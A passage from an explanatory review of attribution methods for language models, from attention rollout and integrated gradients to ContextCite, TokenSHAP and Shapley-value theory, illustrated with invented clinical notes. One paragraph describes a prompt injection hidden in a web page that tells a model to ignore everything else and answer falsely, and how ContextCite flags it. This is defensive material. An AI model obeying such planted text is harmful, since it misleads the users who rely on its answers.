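It is also unclear how much the averaging helps on larger models. Liu and colleagues compared integrated gradients with multiplying the gradient at the actual text by the embedding, which takes less computation. They tested six open language models on two tasks, blanking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients was better in one of the twelve comparisons, about equal in five and worse in six. They used 20 points on each path, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect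 of that number from the effect of the baseline.

### How a model computes attention weights

Attention maps need neither a baseline nor a path. They come from the transformer, the design behind BERT and most chatbots, in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates a vector for each token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which collect information from the other tokens in parallel. A head turns every token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. When it updates token i, it compares that token's query with every key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

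weight of token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ · kₖ / √d)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and d is how many numbers each key contains. The conversion into weights is called softmax. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and a classifier built on BERT takes the marker's final vector as input. Suppose a head is updating the marker in the note "no pain", and its keys have four numbers each, so √d = 2.

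| Token | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| "no" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| "pain" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

A heatmap of this head shows the weight column, with the marker darkest. But "pain" contributes the longest vector to the sum.

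Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that the marker separating two passages contributed little in BERT, although earlier researchers had reported that it received very large weights. They measured the vectors as well as the weights, after the head's final transformation, and found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) criticises many papers for interpreting the weights without accounting for vector length. Weights corrected for length still leave out direction, so they don't show when two long vectors point opposite ways and cancel each other.

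### What a heatmap leaves out

The BERT model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and their texts averaged 122 tokens. Each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which makes more than two million weights for a text of that length. A saliency map shows only one score per token, so these weights have to be reduced to 122 scores. The simplest reduction averages the heads of the last layer and ignores the other eleven layers. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) calls this raw attention.

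By the last layer, a token's vector contains information from other tokens too. The vector at "pain" may have taken in information from "no" several layers earlier, so a high attention weight on "pain" could reflect the denial. Each layer adds what its attention heads collect to the existing vector through a residual connection, so a token's own information can also reach later layers without being reflected in any attention weight.

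Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word raises or lowers a score. In the invented note, "no" lowers the risk and "pain" raises it, but a heatmap would colour both words the same way. The weights don't depend on which output someone wants to explain, so a classifier's heatmap is the same for "will return within thirty days" and "will not return". Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether such weights explain an output at all.

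### Combining the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words. Both average the heads in each layer and then allow for the residual connection by mixing the weights W equally with a table I in which every token gives all its weight to itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these adjusted tables together, layer by layer. For example, a two-layer model might process "no pain" with these adjusted weights. In layer 1, "no" puts 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on "pain", and "pain" puts 0.4 on "no" and 0.6 on itself. In layer 2, "pain" puts 0.1 on "no" and 0.9 on itself. The original word "no" reaches the final vector at "pain" through the layer 1 vectors at both "no" and "pain", so its rollout score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Layer 2 alone would give "no" a score of only 0.1.

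Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. Each route carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the total flow is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for "no" and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for "pain". Abnar and Zuidema calculate that computing time grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow. Doubling the length of a patient's note would therefore multiply the time by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

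"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the input words, on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. It compared their scores with how much the prediction changed when each token was replaced. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage nearly disappeared on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the comparison was with gradients and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The result on a narrow grammar task is therefore weak support for using rollout on clinical notes.

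Rollout assumes an equal mix with I and ignores both the value vectors and the other calculations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors develop. In text generators, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the opening words accumulate weight. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this bias before applying either method.

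### Adding gradients to attention

Attention can also be combined with gradients, which link the scores to a particular output. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes one such method, Grad-SAM. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over all heads and layers. Suppose the gradients for the head in the table above are +0.1 for the marker, +0.5 for "pain" and −2.0 for "no". The products are 0.07, 0.12 and 0. The marker no longer has the highest score, but the explanation now leaves out the denial, because "no" scores zero. To see it, a doctor would have to ask for an explanation of the low-risk output. Other methods add relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the parts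 of each layer in turn, working back to the words.

Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to combine the weights instead of using a fixed rule. ExpNet learned from examples in which people, or in some cases another language model, had marked the words that justified a label. On three tasks it matched human markings better than thirteen other methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which is evidence of plausibility. But Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results don't show what it would highlight when the classifier is wrong and a user most needs a warning.

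### The four methods compared

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Access to the model limits the choice of method before these assumptions matter. A hospital that can reach a model only through a vendor's interface has no access to its gradients or attention weights, so it is left with LIME and SHAP.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for one text | Choices someone must make | What a word's score means |
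|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Output scores | Often 5,000 runs of the model | How to remove words, which samples to draw, kernel width | The word's coefficient in a simple model fitted around the text |
| SHAP | Output scores | Every subset of words for exact values; hundreds or thousands of runs for estimates | How to remove words, number of samples or grouping of words | The word's average effect over all orders of adding words |
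| Integrated gradients | The model's gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Baseline, path, number of steps | The word's share of the change in output between baseline and text |
| Attention maps | Attention weights | One run, plus the work of combining layers | Which heads and layers, how to combine them, whether to include vector lengths | How much weight the model gave the word when mixing information, with no direction of effect |

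## How the methods are adapted to models that generate text

When a chatbot answers a question about a patient's file, it produces a paragraph rather than a single score that LIME or SHAP could explain. The answer may also change from run to run, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The prompt may contain thousands of tokens, so testing many combinations of them takes a lot of computation. A company that sells access to a model may also hide the model's gradients and probabilities from customers.

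### Keeping the answer fixed

Suppose a patient's file contains the sentence "She is allergic to penicillin", and a doctor asks a chatbot whether she can take amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The model answers, "No, she should avoid it." Software can remove part of the prompt and recalculate the probability of this same answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. If the answer has a probability of 0.40 with the allergy sentence and 0.05 without it, the sentence gets a score of log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08.

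Logarithms are convenient because long answers have tiny probabilities. A 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion even if each token has a probability of 0.9. The same calculation works for one claim in a long answer if the software treats the text before it as given.

Shilpika and colleagues use this value function to score single tokens of the prompt without deleting them:

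score of token i = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator averages the answer's probability over every token in the model's vocabulary that could fill the gap, weighted by how well each one fits the rest of the prompt. A text generator gives probabilities only for the next token, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to account for the words after the gap. A negative score means other tokens would have made the answer more probable. In one test, a small Llama model gave a garbled reply to a question about the Cassini space probe. The second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score. When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer.

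Computing this average takes a lot of computing power. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a twenty-token prompt has about a million altered versions. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, on seven prompts. They report that their scores were better than or close to those of five other methods in most cases, but seven prompts are too few to confirm this. They suggest reducing the computation by averaging over only the most likely tokens. They also had to use deterministic settings on their graphics processors, because the probabilities can otherwise differ slightly between runs on the same text.

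### ContextCite scores sentences

Whole sentences are more practical units when the prompt includes long documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call the task context attribution: scoring the parts of the supplied documents by their effect on a generated statement. Their method resembles LIME:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make random versions of the prompt, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
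3. Calculate the probability p of the original answer for each version, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model to the results with Lasso, which sets most of the weights to zero.
5. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

The conversion in step 3 is useful because a linear model can predict any number, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives no extra weight to versions close to the original. A typical version lacks half the sentences, so the scores describe how the model behaves when much of the material is missing.

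Lasso reduces the number of altered prompts needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to score 98 sentences with only 32 altered prompts. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but Lasso can give a good approximation if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Leaving out random combinations of sentences also handles repetition better than leaving out one sentence at a time. Suppose the patient's file mentions the allergy twice, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 with either or both mentions and 0.1 with neither. Leaving out one mention at a time would give each a score of zero, because the other remains. A linear fit to the answer's log-odds across the four possible versions of the file gives each mention a weight of 1.79, before Lasso shrinks the weights.

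Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They measured how well each method found the sentences whose removal made the answer less probable. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite did as well as or better than four alternatives: leaving out one sentence at a time, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. The test somewhat favours ContextCite because both work by removing sentences.

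ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, such as a line telling the model to ignore everything else and give a false answer. It gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of the attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. An auditor who already has a suspicious answer could start with the top-scoring sentence instead of reading every page the model retrieved.

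### TokenSHAP compares newly written answers

An interface that returns only text requires another value function. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, run the model on shortened prompts and compare each new answer with the original one:

v(S) = similarity(answer to the tokens in S, answer to the full prompt)

They measure similarity by the words that two answers share, giving rarer words more weight. This can be misleading. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation. If every word counts equally, their similarity is only 0.60. Adding "not" before "suggested" in the first sentence reverses the advice, yet the similarity to the original is 0.91. A token that reversed the answer could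 therefore get a lower score than one that only changed its phrasing.

TokenSHAP first tests every version of the prompt with one token missing, then a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent, and the software then rescales the scores. The Shapley formula is slightly different because it weights combinations by their size. If an answer has a value of 1 when three particular tokens are all present and 0 otherwise, each of those tokens has a Shapley value of one third, but the difference between its averages over all combinations is one quarter.

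Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether these words got lower scores than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when a language model rated the words. Scores assigned at random had a gap of 0.017, although it should have been about zero. The 0.033 gap is therefore weaker evidence for TokenSHAP than it first appears.

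Extra sampling made the scores more accurate than those from removing single tokens only after the software had tested about 40% of all combinations. For a twenty-token prompt, that would mean generating more than 400,000 answers.

### Random answers and the Shapley guarantees

The guarantees of Shapley values hold only if each combination of words has one fixed value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens when the model gives a different answer each time. Completeness is the first guarantee to fail. In the invented note "no pain", the score for "no" subtracts the output for "pain" alone, and the score for "pain" adds it. These terms cancel in the total only if the model gives the same output for "pain" both times.

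Now suppose the output for "pain" alone is 0.70 when the software scores "no", but 0.80 when it repeats the run to score "pain". The score is then −0.25 for "no" and +0.40 for "pain". These add up to 0.15, although the change from the empty text to the full note is still 0.10.

The other two guarantees are weaker here because they apply only to measured effects. Two words get equal scores if their measured effects are equal in every combination, and a word gets zero if its measured effect is always zero. When answers vary randomly, even an irrelevant word will usually have some measured effect, so a small score does not prove that the word mattered.

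Naudot and colleagues compare four ways to calculate the scores. The table shows how many answers each method needs for a prompt with ten units, such as ten symptoms.

| Method | Answers needed | Completeness | Equal scores for equal effects | Zero for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a new answer each time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values with stored answers | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
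| Shapley values within a sliding window of three units | At most 64, if stored | No | No | Yes |
| Leaving out one unit | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Storing one answer for each combination restores all the guarantees and saves time, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is. The scores may change if someone deletes the stored answers and starts again. Averaging several answers for each combination makes the scores steadier but doesn't guarantee completeness. The sliding window tests combinations only among neighbouring units, so the order in which a doctor lists symptoms can affect their scores.

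Naudot and colleagues tried the four methods on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's interface, with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for the likely disease. They measured similarity between answers using embeddings, which capture meaning better than shared words do. Using stored answers gave scores consistently close to those from the full method. Leaving out one symptom gave more erratic results, and the sliding window fell in between. This was a small illustration with one model, and they do not claim it supports using chatbots for diagnosis.

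### Sources that cause an answer and sources that support it

A source supports an answer if a reader could use it to justify the answer. It causes the answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding supporting sources corroborative attribution and finding causal sources contributive attribution. Chatbots' citations are usually meant to show support, while ContextCite is designed to find causes.

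A passage can cause an answer without supporting it. If a patient's file reads "No allergy to penicillin" and the model answers that the patient is allergic, the misread sentence may have caused the answer, but a search for supporting text would find nothing. ContextCite could identify the sentence, and a doctor who read it would see the mistake. Identifying the cause therefore helps someone investigate how a wrong answer arose, whereas checking whether an answer is right requires text that supports it.

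Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the sentences that caused an answer and then asked the model whether those sentences supported it. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than having the model check answers against all the documents. Finding out whether such sources also help people check answers would require experiments with people.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, want to divide payments among the publishers whose pages a search chatbot uses. Their method breaks the answer into key points, and a language model acting as a judge rates how well each page supports each point. The value of a set of pages is then

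value = Σ weight of key point × best support score among the pages in the set

Exact Shapley values take little computation with this value function. If two pages support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, each gets half of the first 0.6, and the higher-scoring page also gets the remaining 0.3, so their credits are 0.6 and 0.3.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six candidate pages each. On one of the three question sets, its highest-ranked pages had an overlap of 0.88 with the pages human annotators had marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens used by an exact Shapley calculation in which the chatbot wrote a new answer for every combination of pages. KernelSHAP used about fifteen times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

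MaxShapley is more efficient because it never reruns the search chatbot, but this means it can only measure how well each page supports the answer and can't show which pages caused it. A page could get credit for a fact that the chatbot took from somewhere else. Comparing the scores with human labels doesn't test for this, because the labels record relevance.

The scores also depend on the judge. In one example, a judge gave average ratings of 0.3 and 1.0 to two complete answers that meant the same thing. This is one reason Patel and colleagues have the judge rate single points instead. The overlap with human labels was also 0.12 higher when the relevant pages came first than when the pages were shuffled. The researchers shuffle the pages before each judgement to avoid favouring any publisher.

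### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the prompt about amoxicillin also includes a drug guide with a sentence that says amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. The sentence supports the answer, but a model that learned the fact in training would give the same answer without the guide. ContextCite would then score the sentence close to zero, and a doctor might conclude that the sentence is irrelevant.

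In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this problem by training three open models further on cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. They compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and *TokenShapley* (2025). TokenShapley treats the tokens in the prompt as stored examples and uses them to predict the next token of the answer by vote. A token's score rises when adding it shifts the vote towards the token the model produced, and falls when adding it shifts the vote away.

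The methods ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to guess whether a passage's information was already in the model. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

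Trinh and colleagues call the shifting rankings unfaithful because they think a passage that helps answer the question should keep its score whatever the model has learned. That is debatable, because if a score measures a passage's effect on a particular model, it ought to change when the model no longer needs the passage. They also got the near-random guesses using their own adaptations, not the methods as published. They are still right to warn that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned what it contains, and that a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

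Removing text from a prompt doesn't remove knowledge from the model, which limits every method that relies on removal. Someone trying to hold a hospital to its own guidelines therefore can't conclude from a guideline's low score that the chatbot's advice departed from it, or from a correct answer that the chatbot used it.

### What a user of a closed model can compute

A customer who can only send prompts and receive text can still remove parts of a prompt and compare the answers, as TokenSHAP and llmSHAP do. They can also use MaxShapley if they have the pages that the chatbot retrieved. They can't compute integrated gradients or attention maps. ContextCite and probabilistic attribution require the probability of the original answer under altered prompts. An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens the model generates isn't enough, because the model may generate a different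 answer when the prompt changes.

Rauba and colleagues designed a method for customers in this position. It replaces a word in the prompt with others of similar meaning or use, collects many answers to the original prompt and to each altered one, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance. It needs many answers because the model can answer the same prompt in different ways. In their example, a request for legal advice, the answers varied with the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could follow this up by testing many more names.

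With three replacements per word and twenty answers per version, the method would require more than 6,000 answers for a 100-word prompt. Each answer takes more computation if the model writes out long reasoning first. And if an auditor tested 100 words once each at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five would appear to matter by chance even if none did.

Customers also can't remove text that is hidden from them, such as the documents that chatbots often retrieve or the instructions that a vendor may add to the prompt. This text could have caused the answer, but the customer's scores will cover only the visible part. A patient who hears the chatbot's advice from a doctor may not have even that part. To repeat the calculation, someone would need the hospital to have kept the full prompt and the exact version of the model.

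## What mathematical proofs show about the methods

LIME began as a simple model fitted around one text, SHAP as a rule for sharing out a payoff, and integrated gradients as an average of gradients. Researchers have since proved that the three methods are closely related, and that no method with certain properties can reliably answer some questions about a model. A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, so nobody has to repeat it when a new language model appears. The difficulty is deciding whether the assumptions suit language models and text.

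### The additive family

Lundberg and Lee noticed that several methods replace the model with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if the software keeps a word and 0 if it removes it. The φ in front of each z is the word's score, and φ₀ is the starting value with no words. Lundberg and Lee placed six existing methods in this family, including LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. Only Shapley values satisfy all of Lundberg and Lee's axioms, so any other method in the family must violate completeness, consistency or both.

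The invented note "no pain" had a risk score of 0.10 with neither word, 0.10 with "no" alone, 0.70 with "pain" alone and 0.20 with both. Leaving out one word at a time gave "no" −0.50 and "pain" +0.10. These add up to −0.40, although the risk rises by 0.10 between the empty text and the full note, so they don't give a doctor a valid breakdown of that rise. If she wants to compare the full note with the note without "no", −0.50 is the correct difference and SHAP's −0.25 is wrong. The uniqueness theorem is a reason to prefer Shapley values only for someone who already wants every property the axioms require.

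### Three choices behind a removal method

The table sorts some removal methods by the three choices that define them in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). People first used most of these methods on images or tabular data.

| Method | How it removes a part | What it examines | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one part (occlusion) | Sets it to zero | The prediction | Change when that part goes |
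| PredDiff | Averages over values that fit the remaining parts | The prediction | Change when that part goes |
| LIME, for images | Uses a default value | The prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Averages over values from the data, whether or not they fit | The prediction | Shapley values |
| LossSHAP | Averages over values that fit the remaining parts | The error in the prediction | Shapley values |

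LossSHAP needs to know the right answer, so it suits a developer reviewing past mistakes better than a doctor with a new patient.

The choices are largely interchangeable. In the longer version of their work, Covert and colleagues mixed them to create and compare more than 60 new methods. Changing one choice at a time can help explain why two saliency maps conflict. If a hospital runs LIME with deleted words and SHAP with padding tokens, it can't tell whether the removal rule or the summary caused the conflict. Running both with padding tokens would separate the two effects.

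### Who gets the credit for a joint effect

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, break the model's output into one piece for every set of words. For "no pain", the pieces are

0.20 = 0.10 (no words) + 0 ("no" alone) + 0.60 ("pain" alone) − 0.50 (the two together)

The last piece is what the smaller sets leave unexplained, 0.20 − 0.10 − 0 − 0.60 = −0.50. It represents the denial, which belongs to the pair, not to either word alone. A list of single-word scores has no entry for a pair, so each method has to assign the −0.50 somewhere.

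| Summary | "no" | "pain" | What happens to the −0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one word to the empty text | 0 | +0.60 | Neither word gets any |
| SHAP | −0.25 | +0.35 | Each word gets half |
| Leaving out one word | −0.50 | +0.10 | Each word gets all of it |

Gevaert and Saeys prove that, under mild conditions, every removal-based attribution is a weighted combination of this kind, even if the method was not derived from game theory. A twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and more than a million sets in total, and all their joint effects have to be summarized in twenty scores. SHAP highlights "pain" in a note that denies pain because it divides a joint effect equally between two words with very different roles.

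Gevaert and Saeys are also sceptical of choosing a method by its axioms, since several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still give contradictory explanations. They propose axioms about the function the model computes, to allow guarantees about, for instance, an input the model ignores.

### Linear fits over different neighbourhoods

Describing methods in terms of removal doesn't cover integrated gradients, which takes a word out completely only at the baseline. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a description that covers both kinds of method. Each method finds the linear model with the smallest average error over a neighbourhood, meaning a set of altered inputs and how much each one counts, for a chosen neighbourhood and measure of error. They prove that this description fits eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, leaving out one part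 of the input, plain gradients and integrated gradients.

For LIME and KernelSHAP, the neighbourhood consists of texts with words missing, and the error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. For integrated gradients, the neighbourhood is the line from the baseline to the input, and the error is the squared difference between the models' slopes. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the error is smallest when that slope equals the language model's average slope along the line. Integrated gradients calculates this average.

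The framework does not cover DeepLIFT, although DeepLIFT belongs to Lundberg and Lee's family of methods. It also excludes Grad-CAM, a method for images that combines gradients with a network's internal activity.

One linear model of the invented note reproduces the full note and the versions with one word missing, as LIME does at its default width. Another uses the Shapley values.

| Words kept | Real model | Linear model near the full note | Linear model from Shapley values |
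|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| "pain" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| "no" and "pain" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first is badly wrong about the empty text. The second is wrong by 0.25 about each single word and predicts a negative risk for "no". Every linear model misses at least one of the four scores by at least 0.125, a quarter of the joint effect.

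Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. For any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best available linear model. Searching for the best explanation is therefore futile until someone specifies which altered inputs matter.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods by a principle called model recovery, under which the explanation should exactly reproduce any model that is itself linear. This is a reasonable minimum, but a model that handles "no pain" correctly isn't linear in its words, so a method can pass and still explain the model's output for the note poorly. Another of their observations is easier to act on. Statisticians normally check a fitted model on data they didn't use to fit it, but Han and colleagues know of no LIME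 software that does so. A hospital could hold back some of the altered texts and report how well LIME's linear model predicts the model's outputs on them. If it predicts them poorly, the doctor would know that the highlights describe the model badly even for texts similar to the note.

### Why integrated gradients matched SHAP on "no pain"

Integrated gradients and SHAP gave the same scores for the invented note, −0.25 and +0.35. The explanation comes from a result by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses to speed up calculations. Suppose the software keeps each of the other words with probability q, and S is the resulting set. Then

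φᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[v(S with i) − v(S)] dq

Here E means the average over the random sets. The Shapley value of word i is the average effect of adding it, taken first over the random sets for a given q and then over all values of q from 0 to 1. Adding "no" changes the risk by −0.50 if "pain", the only other word, is present and by nothing if it isn't, so the average effect for a given q is −0.50q. Averaging over q gives a Shapley value of −0.25.

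Integrated gradients had the same expression to average. With both words present to degree α, the gradient for "no" was −0.50α. The two agree because the smooth function in that example,

F(n, p) = 0.10 + 0.60p − 0.50np,

is also the average risk when the software keeps "no" with probability n and "pain" with probability p. Such a function is called multilinear: if all the variables but one stay fixed, it changes at a constant rate.

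A neural network has no reason to behave like this. A point halfway between a mask and "pain" is a vector that the network has to process, and its output there needn't be the average of its outputs for the mask and the word. Suppose the network's function has an extra term:

F(n, p) = 0.10 + 0.60p − 0.50np + 3np(1 − p)

The extra term is zero when p is 0 or 1, so all four real texts keep their risk scores and the SHAP values stay the same. Integrated gradients now gives "no" +0.25 and "pain" −0.15. These still add up to 0.10, but a doctor would conclude from these values that the denial of pain raised the risk. The change comes from how the network responds to a half-present "pain", which no patient's note can contain. The example is extreme, and the mathematics doesn't show how far real language models depart from the multilinear case.

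*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley methods in terms of paths from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method averages over paths that change each variable fully before changing the next. The Aumann-Shapley method, which integrated gradients applies to neural networks, uses the straight path. For sufficiently regular functions, the average over random paths approaches the straight-path result as the steps get smaller.

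### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Raw attention weights fit none of these descriptions. They come from a single run in which nothing is removed or fitted, and in each head they add up to 1 whatever the patient's risk. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) confirm that neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. But they prove that attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities, does give Shapley values, at least layer by layer. They recommend using it alongside more traditional explanations.

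*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends attention flow to other kinds of transformer and describes its theoretical link to Shapley values as trivial. It defines the value of a set of words as the sum of their separate flows. In the earlier two-layer example, "no" had a flow of 0.5 and "pain" a flow of 0.7. Including "no" therefore raises the total by 0.5 whatever order the words are added in, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Under this definition, any list of numbers would be Shapley values, including raw attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof about raw weights must therefore depend on a stricter value function.

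The scores change if the value of a set is defined as the flow its words can send at the same time. The pipes into the last vector hold only 1.0, so the two words can't send 1.2 units together, and their Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.6. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* also raises the possibility that the original construction breaks the rule of equal scores for equal contributions, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky didn't set it out formally enough to be sure. Either way, these scores divide up a flow of attention rather than the patient's risk, so the name "Shapley value" gives a doctor no extra reason to rely on them.

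### One formula, many Shapley values

The same problem affects SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that people can apply Shapley's formula to a model in so many ways, with such different results, that its uniqueness becomes meaningless. Some versions give credit to inputs the model never uses. They propose Baseline Shapley instead, which has its own uniqueness proof but still requires the user to choose the baseline.

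*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the trouble with these explanations to two ways of removing an input. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP uses a conditional value function, which averages the output over realistic cases that contain the remaining inputs. An interventional value function replaces the removed inputs with values chosen without regard to the remaining ones.

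To see what can go wrong with the conditional kind, suppose hospital software adds a "symptom" tag to every note that contains the word "pain", and to no others. The tag carries the same information as the word. Keep the four risk scores from the invented note, and apply Kumar and colleagues' formulas:

| Units scored | "no" | "pain" | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | −0.25 | +0.35 | not scored |
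| Two words and the tag | −0.33 | +0.22 | +0.22 |

The largest score moves from "pain" to "no", and the result is the same whether or not the model reads the tag. If one of two matching inputs were sensitive, such as a patient's ethnicity, and the other looked harmless, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers by counting the inputs differently.

Researchers disagree about whether an unused input should ever get credit. According to Kumar and colleagues, some welcome this because it can expose a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Others find it paradoxical to credit an input when changing it has no effect. An interventional value function never credits an unused input, but it requires the model to score impossible cases, such as a note with the tag but without the word. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration that a developer could exploit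 this. The model gave discriminatory outputs on realistic records but fair outputs on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates, so its explanations looked fair.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional approach as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Kumar and colleagues object that it requires a separate distribution for every subset of inputs, and that estimating these distributions requires another model. Information about causes can help decide which of two matching inputs should get the credit, but the explanation then depends on that information too. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

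*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant inputs in functions with yes/no inputs and outputs. Suppose a rule flags a patient only if the note mentions both fever and cough, and a note mentions only cough. The missing fever is enough to guarantee that the patient isn't flagged. The paper counts the cough as irrelevant because it appears in no minimal set of input values that guarantees this outcome. But if all four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the cough gets a Shapley value of +0.125, compared with −0.375 for the missing fever. The paper also proves that with more inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

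"Refutation" seems too strong a word, because before anyone knew about the fever, the cough made a flag more likely, and +0.125 is a fair measure of that. But a doctor who takes the highest score as the reason for a result could focus on the wrong symptom.

### When retraining reverses the ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, considers what happens when a developer retrains a model. It asks for a ranking of inputs that matches each model's importance scores, stays the same across retrained models, and puts every pair of inputs in order. The paper calls the last property completeness, which here does not mean that scores add up.

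The proof takes four lines. Suppose "shortness" and "breath" nearly always occur together, and one trained model relies more on "shortness" while another relies more on "breath". Any ranking that puts one word above the other and stays the same for both models misrepresents one of the models.

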